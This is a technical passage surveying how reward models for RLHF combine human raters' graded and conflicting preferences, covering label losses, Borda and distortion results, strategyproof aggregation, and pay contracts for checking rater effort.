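They started from how developers train reward models. Raters often give graded comparisons, but common losses first reduce each grade to two or three classes: A is better, B is better, or perhaps neither. The reward model then learns to predict

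(votes for A) / (votes for A + votes for B)

A variant counts each neutral vote as half a vote for A. The developer doesn't have to calculate this average, because adding up the losses from separate votes has the same effect. A developer can also count only scores above a chosen strength, whichever response they favor. In the running example, ignoring slight preferences leaves +3 and −3, so the target becomes 0.5.

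To test alternatives, Kagrecha and colleagues needed far more scores per item than preference datasets usually contain. They recruited 40 people in Thailand, mostly students and freelancers, and kept the data from 39. Each answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of different generations, on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. A language model wrote the questions, 22 of which were repeats. On the repeated questions, the average person changed their score by 1.5 points, with individuals ranging from less than half a point to more than four.

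The researchers split the people into groups of 20 and 19. The task was to predict how the scores of the 19 would be distributed from the scores of some of the 20. The baseline, regularised averaging, mixes the observed distribution with a prior one. For any point y on the scale,

predicted share at or below y = γ × prior share + (1 − γ) × observed share

where the researchers tune γ. If two of five people score at or below −1, the prior share is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the prediction is 0.43. Scores of −1 and −5 have exactly the same effect on this prediction, because each counts only as "at or below −1".

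The alternative was a small neural network trained on questions that the 19 people had also scored. Its input was the original scores, with each person's score always in the same position, so it could learn individual habits. For example, a −1 from someone who is usually harsh may be a sign that others' scores will be positive.

On the five-point scale, the network needed about 44 per cent fewer people than regularised averaging to make equally good predictions, roughly ten instead of 18. On the 11-point scale it needed 54 per cent fewer. On binary scores it still needed about 17 people to match averaging with 18, because regularised averaging discards no information when scores are binary.

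When the researchers measured errors with losses like those of reward models, the savings were smaller, at 29 per cent on a five-point scale and 36 per cent on an 11-point scale. Training the network also requires extra scores. In their example, averaging uses 20 scores on each of 10,000 items, or 200,000 in all. The network uses 14 scores per item and another 20 on each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in all, for a net saving of 20 per cent.

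Kagrecha and colleagues argue that their findings from attitude questions extend to model answers, but they did not test this. Nobody in their experiment compared two answers, and they did not train a reward model. They assume that equally good labels produce equally good reward models. They also derived the binary and five-point scores from the 11-point ones, but people might answer differently on a shorter scale.

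Missing scores are probably the biggest practical obstacle. All 39 people answered every question, whereas Wang and colleagues spread their items over thousands of raters, so a network would have little data on most raters. With five raters per item, a 29 per cent saving would also be only one or two scores per item. The method looks more promising for a stable panel that scores many of the same items.

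### Hard labels, soft labels and margins

However a developer combines the scores, the reward model's loss determines how much of the result affects training. A hard label records only the winner, while a soft label gives each answer a probability, such as the 60 per cent vote share. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same expected objective as training on the vote share. The choice that matters is therefore whether to keep the split or replace it with a majority label.

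Graded scores allow further options. For a vote in which the chosen answer leads by d in reward, and the rater gave a preference of strength m, the main losses are:

- margin loss, −ln σ(d − m), which asks for a larger lead when the preference is stronger
- scaled loss, −m ln σ(d), which counts a stronger preference more heavily
- graded soft label, −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), where the developer assigns a probability p to each grade, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

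These choices give different rewards for the same votes. Applying each loss separately to the five scores, with strengths of 1 and 3, produces the following gaps between A and B if the network can set the gaps freely.

| Training signal | Fitted gap r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Grows without limit |
| Separate votes, or vote share | 0.41 |
| Scaled votes | 0.22 |
| Graded soft labels | 0.20 |
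| Votes with margins | 1.0 |

Scaling narrows the gap between A and B because the strengths total five for A and four for B. Margins widen it because the +3 and −3 votes nearly cancel, while the two +1 votes keep pushing strongly towards A until it leads by about 1. A developer can therefore change how strongly the policy is pushed towards A by changing the loss, without collecting new judgements.

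*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) argues for scaling. If a reward model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher although raters strongly preferred the other one, the ordinary loss is 3.0, the margin loss 6.0 and the scaled loss 9.1. Training with the scaled loss therefore concentrates on serious mistakes and gives less influence to slight preferences, where rater errors are more common. Wang and colleagues later adopted the scaled loss because it had outperformed the other two in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

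Later results are less clear. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these losses with a version of the previous section's ordered model that learns the cutoffs between grades from the data. They trained three language models on each of two HelpSteer datasets and tested how often the resulting reward models preferred the better answer. Averaging their six results on each benchmark gives these accuracies.

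| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Graded soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned cutoffs, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned cutoffs had the best average on both benchmarks, but they came first in only three of the six RewardBench comparisons. Scaling came first in two and graded soft labels in one. Whether margins or scaling ranks higher depends on the benchmark, and the tables have no error bars, so a difference of a point or so is weak evidence for either method.

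Performance also hardly changed when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one level, because the learned cutoffs could move too. However, their model uses the same cutoffs for everyone, so it can adjust for a habit that raters share but not for how one rater uses the scale. Adjusting for individual raters would require separate cutoffs for each, as in the Rasch model.

The margin can also depend on how much raters disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model produce ten votes for each pair, and used a margin of 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. They compared the reward model's predictions with three people's estimates of how a larger group would vote. The correlation barely changed on the kinds of data used in training, from 0.73 to 0.75, but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on other data. The other data had only 50 pairs,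 so that improvement could be chance.

The evidence on whether to train on majority labels or separate votes is also mixed. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models scored the two responses in contested pairs about as far apart as those in pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's vote. Training on separate votes should keep the gaps on contested pairs small, as in the table of fitted gaps, but a real network must also recognise from the text which pairs people will dispute, and these models apparently did not.

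Ordinary classifiers have done better with soft labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained them on three datasets where people often disagree, covering images, politeness and whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels matched or beat majority labels in accuracy on all three, and reduced the KL divergence between the predictions and the raters' distribution by 32 per cent.

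Soft labels work less well when the question has a definite answer and the votes are poor evidence for it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution, using labels based on a language model's eight attempts to finish the solution from that step. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after unreliable examples were removed. A correct step remains correct even if half the attempts to continue from it fail, so a soft label of 0.5 would be misleading.

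A developer can also keep raters' judgements separate. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people on whether an AI agent's messages revealed private details or left out necessary ones. One reward came from a model trained on the average of the graded preferences and the share of raters who had flagged a leak. A second came from a language model, not trained for the task, that read each rater's labels and written explanation for the same prompt before comparing new answers. For all three policies trained, the second reward produced more messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important. For one policy, the share was 33 per cent, against 26 per cent with the first reward. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the first reward model learned from neither the explanations nor the labels for omissions.

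## Combining raters who want different things

Correcting for raters' severity or carelessness won't resolve disagreements between raters who want different things from an answer. A developer who trains one model for everybody must choose how much each preference counts, or the usual training method will determine it by default.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority may be unable to afford college without the grant.

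Suppose the two groups value the answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Well-off users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Leaves it out | 7 | 1 | 5.8 |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average. But a binary vote records a difference of 8 in the same way as a difference of 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the one that leaves the grant out wins 80 per cent of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

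Graded votes solve this only if the scale is long enough. With the scaled loss from the previous section, low-income users would contribute 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and well-off users 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so mentioning the grant would lead by ln(1.6/0.8) ≈ 0.69. If the scale stopped at 3, low-income users would contribute only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and leaving the grant out would lead by ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29.

When there are more than two answers, the result depends on each answer's Borda count, its average chance of beating the others. The name comes from an old voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry rewards rank answers in order of their Borda counts if the data are unlimited, raters compare every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any reward.

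For example, suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats each rival head to head, but B gets the highest reward. If raters had compared only A and B, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's. Adding C, which everyone likes less than B, puts B ahead. The fitted rewards imply that A would beat B only 42 per cent of the time, because no set of three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to select the head-to-head winner among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda.

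B may still be the better choice, since every rater places it first or second. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, so how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another matters only through the number of other answers ranked between them. Very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average. This hurts the low-income students, but it limits the influence of a few people with extreme tastes.

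Borda counts and average values rank answers the same way if individuals' values vary around the average in the same random pattern for every answer. The rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others. In real training, the match with Borda is only approximate, partly because raters see some pairs more often than others.

### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far this can lower the average value that users receive. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

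P(prefers A to B) = σ(β × (value of A − value of B))

The number β measures how consistently users choose the better answer. A user choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 73 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 99 per cent if β is 5. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained policy delivers, for the least favourable population of users. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average value they could have had.

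If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which nobody can identify the best answer from the votes. Take β = 5, and suppose that a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four-fifths value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

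This happens because the logistic curve is steepest where a user is nearly indifferent. A preference of 0.1 moves the chance of a vote 12 percentage points from an even split, while a preference ten times as strong moves it 49 points, only about four times as far.

Some inconsistency among raters therefore helps, because it makes weak preferences look different from strong ones. If we divide the Pell Grant values by ten, mentioning the grant wins 52 per cent of comparisons for β = 1, 50 per cent for β = 5 and 42 per cent for β = 10. With perfectly consistent raters, it wins only 20 per cent.

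Without a KL penalty, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is roughly double the unavoidable minimum, but never more than the square of that minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the minimum exactly. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy the developer would allow. In the three-answer example, it would choose A.

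Keeping the policy close to its starting model can make RLHF's loss far greater. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c that the starting model almost never gives, so in practice the policy can choose only between a and b. The rewards of a and b then depend mainly on how each fared against c. If a tiny group of raters loves b, while nearly everyone else finds a somewhat useful and b worthless, b can still beat c slightly more often than a does, and RLHF then favours b. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion grows exponentially with β in examples like this, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. They leave open how large the loss can become when raters compare answers drawn from the starting model.

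These figures come from populations constructed to defeat the method, so losses in ordinary populations may be much smaller. Nash learning's guarantee also applies to the average across all users. With consistent raters, Nash learning would still choose the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, because that answer wins most comparisons.

### Protecting the minority

One remedy, used by MaxMin-RLHF, is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant gives the worse-off group 6 and leaving it out gives 1, so the method favours mentioning it. But this lets a small group block an answer that almost everyone wants. If 95 per cent of users value an answer at 9 and 5 per cent value it at 2, it loses to an answer that everyone values at 3.

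The method must also compare groups, but Bradley-Terry rewards do not provide a way to do this because only the differences between them have meaning. The developer must choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which groups the method protects.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts probabilities for a fixed set of values. They tested both on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which of the two a rater had judged.

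The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of them. The version with fixed values did so for 32 per cent when it ranked answers by their average, but for only 13 per cent when it ranked them by the lowest percentile of the predicted distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the standard model. The improvement came from caution about disputed answers. This caution has the same drawback as protecting the worst-off group, which is that a popular answer can lose because a few people strongly dislike it. The researchers did not train a policy on these reward models.

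A developer who knows something about each user can give different users different answers. If half of users value only answer A and the other half only answer B, any policy that treats all users alike satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that recognises the two groups can satisfy all of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for training a policy of the second kind from one comparison per user. With enough data, the policy meets the minimum distortion bound within every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting model to give that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

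The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons for training and held-out ratings to measure the result. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. However, the developer must know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and must collect enough comparisons from the smallest group. Separate reward models for different people have a similar problem. According to *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, they reduce bias but increase variance, because each model learns from less data.

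### When exaggeration pays

All of these methods assume that raters report their real preferences. A rater who cares how the model turns out may get a model they like more by misreporting, which is a different problem from guessing to save effort.

Suppose three raters' true scores for an answer are 3, 4 and 4, and each wants the combined score to be as close as possible to their own. If all three report honestly, the mean is 3.67. If the first rater reports 1 instead of 3, the mean falls to 3, which is what that rater wanted. The other two can respond by each reporting 5, which brings the mean back to 3.67, but then none of the three reported scores matches the rater's true score.

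With three raters, the median stays at 4 whether the first reports 3, 2 or 1, but the mean falls by a third of a point for each point that rater exaggerates downward. A rater whose true score is below the median can move it only by reporting a score above it, which pushes the result further from what they want.

Raters can also gain by lying in binary comparisons when there are three or more answers. With only two, voting for the one you like less cannot help you. In the earlier example, B comes first although three of the five raters prefer A. If two of those three falsely claim to prefer C to B, while still answering truthfully about A, B's Borda count falls from 70 to 50 per cent and A comes first with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this incentive from Borda count.

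Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under methods designed for raters who want different things. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain this way. In one of their examples, each answer has two features, here called detail and warmth. Answer a has 1/2 of each, while answer b has 3/4 detail and no warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. A method that maximises the raters' total value chooses a, because its total is 1 and b's is 3/4.

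Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Their reported value for a falls to 0, so the totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b. The method switches to b, and the first rater's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The same trick works on MaxMin-RLHF if the second rater weights both features equally. By claiming to get nothing from a, the first rater appears to be the worst-off person, whom the method is meant to protect.

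### The price of honest reports

Misreporting can harm the other raters far more than it benefits the rater who does it. Suppose nine raters each give citations a weight of 1, and a tenth cares slightly about tone. Answer a scores 0.99 on citations. Answer b scores 0.01 on tone and 1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the tenth rater claims to give bullet points a weight of 9, the reported totals are 8.91 for a and 9 for b. The method therefore chooses b, even though its true total is 0.01.

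Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment. This example works only because the tenth rater can claim a preference as strong as everybody else's combined. With binary comparisons, a rater makes such a claim by always choosing the same way. When two answers differ by one unit on a feature, fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives that feature a weight of 1 for a rater who picks the higher answer 73 per cent of the time, and a weight of 9 for one who almost never picks the lower.

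Ruling out every such gain can greatly reduce the total value to raters. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and no voter can manipulate it, it must always follow the same voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF. With ten raters, for example, a method might always obey the first. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to each of the other nine. The method picks her favourite, for a total value of about 1, although the other answer would give nearly 10. In the worst case, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the optimum with k raters, and choosing at random between methods doesn't improve this bound. The loss is small if raters largely agree.

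To do better, they relax the requirement and allow a small gain from lying. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs), the weights that make a rater's choices most probable:

1. Estimate each rater's weight on every feature from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median rater's weight on each feature separately.
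4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three raters assign weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.3 to detail. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.5, so either would favour more detail. If the third rater claims −5 instead, the mean falls to −1.17 and a policy based on it would remove detail, while the median stays at 0.5.

The guarantee needs strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the policy must be able to change each feature independently. For example, if more detail always made answers longer, a rater could lie about detail to influence length. Each rater's comparisons must also cover the whole range of possible policies, because a lie could push the policy anywhere in that range.

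Under these assumptions, the bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the optimum has two parts. One shrinks as raters are added. The other grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks with the square root of comparisons per rater, so doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant. The method therefore suits a small, stable panel better than thousands of occasional raters.

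The claim that the method approaches the optimum also requires the median weight to approach the mean as raters are added, which can fail if preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 80 per cent of users give mentioning the grant a weight of −1 and 20 per cent give it +8. The mean is +0.8 but the median is −1, however many users take part. Using the median stops raters from gaining influence by pretending to care intensely, but it also gives no extra influence to those who really do.

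### Payments and changing weights

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without discarding strong preferences. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share the cost of one fine-tuned model. Each group reports how much it values different answers, and the provider maximises the total reported value minus a KL or similar penalty. Without payments, a group that values every answer to some degree, but not all equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

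Their remedy extends a standard auction rule, under which each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the detail-and-warmth example, ignoring the KL penalty, the first group pays nothing if it reports honestly, because the second group would have chosen a anyway. The first group then keeps a value of 1/2. If the first group lies to get b, the second group loses 1/2, so the first group must pay 1/2 and keeps only 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

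Such payments require participants to express their values in money and accept being charged. This is plausible for hospitals buying a shared service but awkward for raters who expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that payments are often impractical, so their method doesn't use them.

They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that changes raters' influence over time. Raters give feedback one after another, and the scheme combines it in a weighted average. It gradually identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights to encourage honesty. The scheme doesn't charge raters, but they must return often enough to care about their future influence. It also assumes there is a standard their feedback should match. If raters simply want different things, a scheme like this could mistake an unusual preference for inaccuracy. Hao and Duan's raters also care about the estimated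 reward, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume they care about the policy it produces.

### Do paid raters have a reason to lie?

A contractor who compares answers for a few hours may never use the finished model, and rarely sees how any label affected it. Their influence is also small, because one rater among three can change an item's label, but that item is one of thousands in the training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic rater could achieve, but they don't measure how often raters try. Their analysis seems a better fit for people with a stake in the result, such as customers who share a model or campaigners who coordinate their feedback on a political topic.

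Contractors have a more immediate reason to misreport their preferences, because they want to keep the job. Coyne notes that when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it compared applicants' judgements with its researchers' and generally rejected people who agreed less than 75 per cent of the time. A rater whose preferences differ from the researchers' does better on such a test by predicting the researchers' answers. Paying raters for agreeing with each other can similarly encourage them to give the answers they expect from others.

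### What the ratings stand for

Whether that counts as misreporting depends on what the developer wants from the ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, so their job is to predict the designers' preferences. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Under the evidence model, raters help the designers learn something new, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, raters have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the public.

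These roles call for different raters, checks and aggregation rules.

| Role of the ratings | Suitable raters | Suitable check | How to combine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels | A single label, which designers may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters | A single label is usually enough |
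| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Neither of these | The share holding each view |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither of these | Majority rule by default, but fairness may require another rule |

Strategic misreporting matters most in the last two rows, where the developer needs to know the rater's own preference. Treating disagreement as error also does the most harm there. Coyne criticises pipelines that recruit a varied group to represent different people, then average away their differences or remove those who disagree with the designers. A company that calls its raters representatives while keeping control in this way may also appear to hand over responsibility that it still has.

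Vague instructions can mix raters' roles within one dataset. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne objects that they could not tell whether this meant company policy, community standards or their own opinion. He recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of question. The company's own judgement may be enough to settle a chatbot's tone, but questions about medication doses require factual evidence, and questions about offensiveness require evidence about community standards. Politically controversial questions call for representatives with authority.

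The Pell Grant question could fall under any of the three roles. Designers who want their chatbot to help students afford college can instruct it to mention the grant, whatever most users prefer. If they are unsure whether the information helps, they should ask people who know about student finance. If they want to know what users like to read, the 80 to 20 split is the finding. If they want users to decide, they need a representative group and a defensible reason for any extra weight they give to the students who need the money.

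## Paying raters for passing a quality check

A company that buys ratings can check some of them and tie the rater's pay to the result. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask which check gives the company the most information about a rater, and which form of pay makes the best use of that check.

The model defines a rater's effort level, η, as the share of answer pairs the rater judges carefully. The rater chooses at random for the rest. Careful judgements follow the split of opinion among people in general, so if 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, a careful judgement favours A with probability 0.8. A rater with η = 0.7 then picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Guessing therefore makes preferences look weaker. A Bradley-Terry reward model would score A 1.39 higher than the other answer if all raters were fully careful, but only 0.90 higher if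 they all had η = 0.7.

The rater knows η and the company doesn't. Care takes effort, and each further increase in η costs at least as much effort as the one before. A rater who has taken the job picks the η with the best balance between expected pay and effort. (This rater may slack but has no wish to lie. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a model in which raters choose both how hard to try and whether to report truthfully.)

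### Comparing a rater with an expert

The usual check is to have an expert judge n of the rater's items and count how often the two agree. A guess agrees with the expert half the time. A careful judgement does better only to the extent that both people lean the same way:

P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

Here p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, pₑ is the probability that the expert does, and c measures how much the check reveals about effort. The last column assumes that the expert's opinions follow the same split as everyone else's and that every item splits people equally. It gives roughly how many checks it takes to distinguish a rater with η = 1 from one with η = 0.8, with a 5 per cent chance of misjudging either.

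| Split among careful people | c | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Agreement at η = 1 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 0.04 | 51.6% | 52.0% | 170,000 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.36 | 64.4% | 68.0% | 1,900 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.64 | 75.6% | 82.0% | 440 |
| 95 to 5 | 0.81 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 190 |

On close comparisons, careful people disagree with the expert almost as often as guessers do, so agreement says very little about effort.

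Real datasets mix close and clear items, and a clever test could give more weight to the clear ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest error rate that any test could achieve, even one given the true split on every item. On three of their four datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checked items per rater. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimated splits, which came from reward models or from scores, and UltraFeedback's scores came from a language model.

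If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly review would require experts to re-judge a few hundred of them. A company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to check their work.

A fixed pass mark for agreement is also harder to reach on items that divide people more. OpenAI used a 75 per cent mark to screen applicants to be InstructGPT raters. Coyne describes this mark as "soft", and OpenAI combined it with a comparison of rankings and a score for answers written to sensitive prompts. In the model, 75 per cent agreement corresponds to η = 0.78 if every item splits people 90 to 10. If every item split them 80 to 20, a fully careful rater would average only 68 per cent and usually fail.

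### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with themselves. The company hides n repeated items among the ordinary ones and counts how often the rater gives the same label both times. Guesses match half the time, while careful judgements match unless the rater changes their mind, which happens with probability δ/2. The chance of a consistent pair is again (1 + cη)/2, this time with c = 1 − δ.

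In the main simulations, δ is 0.02, so c = 0.98. A fully careful rater is then consistent on 99 per cent of pairs, and one with η = 0.8 on 89 per cent. About 50 repeated items distinguish these two raters as well as 440 expert checks do on items that split people 90 to 10. Other people's votes don't matter, because each rater is compared only with their own earlier answers. Repeats also take only the rater's time, but they add no new items to the dataset.

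The advantage depends on careful raters being very consistent. If they contradicted themselves on one pair in ten (δ = 0.2), the same test would need about 200 repeats. People probably change their minds most often on close comparisons, where expert checks are weakest and the company most needs an alternative.

The formula also applies only if the rater takes the same care with an item both times it appears. If the rater decides afresh each time whether to be careful, both judgements have to be careful, so η² replaces η. At η = 0.8, this lowers the share of consistent pairs from 89 to 81 per cent.

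### A bonus for 45 consistent pairs

The simplest way to use such a check is a binary contract, with base pay and a fixed bonus for passing. Suppose c = 0.98 and the company repeats 50 items, paying the bonus if at least 45 of the pairs are consistent.

| Effort level η | Chance that a pair is consistent | Chance of the bonus | Gain in that chance from raising η by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.3% | 18% | 2.4 points |
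| 0.8 | 89.2% | 54% | 4.5 points |
| 0.9 | 94.1% | 93% | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 99.0% | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

The last column is the marginal incentive. It peaks near η = 0.81, about where the rater's expected number of consistent pairs is 45, and falls on both sides, as the bell curve for a single cutoff does.

What the rater does also depends on the cost of care. Let the bonus be $10, and let effort level η cost the rater the equivalent of $10 × η². Full care then costs $10, and the marginal cost at any level is 20η dollars per unit of η. The marginal incentive, ten dollars times the slope of the bonus curve, crosses this line twice:

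1. Below η = 0.65, a little more care costs more than it adds to the expected bonus.
2. Between 0.65 and 0.91, it adds more than it costs.
3. Above 0.91, it again costs more than it adds.

The rater's best choice is therefore either no care at all or η = 0.91. At 0.91 the rater wins the bonus 95 per cent of the time, earning $9.50 on average for effort that costs $8.30. That leaves the rater $1.20 better off than guessing everything. Full care would cost $10 and earn almost exactly $10. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough checks, the rater settles at the upper crossing, a little above the effort level that would just meet the pass mark on average.

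The size of the bonus has little effect on this choice except at a threshold between $8 and $9. With an $8 bonus, no level of care is worth the effort, so the rater guesses on every item. With a $9 bonus, the best choice is about 0.91, and it stays there with a $10 bonus.

Adding checks does not automatically make raters more careful either. If the company repeats 200 items and asks for 180 consistent pairs, the pass mark is still 90 per cent, but the result depends less on luck. A rater who stayed at η = 0.91 would now fail only 0.3 per cent of the time. That much care is no longer worth the effort to the rater, who drops to about η = 0.885 and fails 2.5 per cent of the time. To get the original level of care, the company has to raise the pass mark as it adds checks.

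### What imperfect checking costs the company

If the company could see η directly, it would pay a fixed sum for the effort level it wanted. With imperfect checks, a rater who does what the company wants may still miss the bonus. Most people dislike such gambles, and a rater offered a 95 per cent chance of $10 might be just as happy with $9.30 for certain. The company then pays $9.50 on average for a gamble worth $9.30 to the rater, and the 20-cent difference is wasted. For small gambles, this waste is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay.

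Liu, Wang and colleagues call the difference from perfect monitoring the gap, and ask how quickly it shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. Under binary contracts, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Under linear contracts, where pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also prove that no contract can shrink the gap faster than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the gap to a quarter of its size under a linear contract, but only to about 44 per cent under a binary one.

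The slow rate for the bonus comes from the rater's response to better checks. A second paper, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derives it for checks whose scores follow a normal distribution around the rater's quality θ, with a standard deviation of 1. If the rater needs an average score of at least τ over n checks, then

marginal incentive = bonus × √(n/2π) × e^(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

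Setting this equal to the marginal cost of effort gives the rater's margin above the pass mark τ. Suppose the bonus is $10 and the marginal cost is $10 per unit of quality. With 100 checks, the rater aims 0.17 above the pass mark and fails 4.8 per cent of the time. With 10,000 checks, the rater aims only 0.027 above it and still fails 0.3 per cent of the time, whereas a rater who kept the 0.17 margin would almost never fail. In an ordinary statistical test, errors fall exponentially as the data grow because the quantity being measured is fixed. Here failures fall more slowly because the rater aims closer to the pass mark as the number of checks grows.

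A linear contract pays the same amount for each additional consistent pair, so the rater has no threshold to aim for. In the example with 50 repeats, paying about 74 cents per consistent pair would lead the rater to choose η = 0.91, as the bonus does, but the standard deviation of the pay would be $1.18 instead of $2.18.

Under linear pay, someone who guesses everything would collect $18.60, because guessers are consistent on half the pairs. A rater at η = 0.91 would average $35.20, compared with $9.50 from the bonus, so base pay must be $25.70 lower for the job to cost the company the same in total. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow base pay to fall this far, even below zero in their simulations. If the job's ordinary wage is too small to cut by that much, linear pay may cost the company more than it saves in risk.

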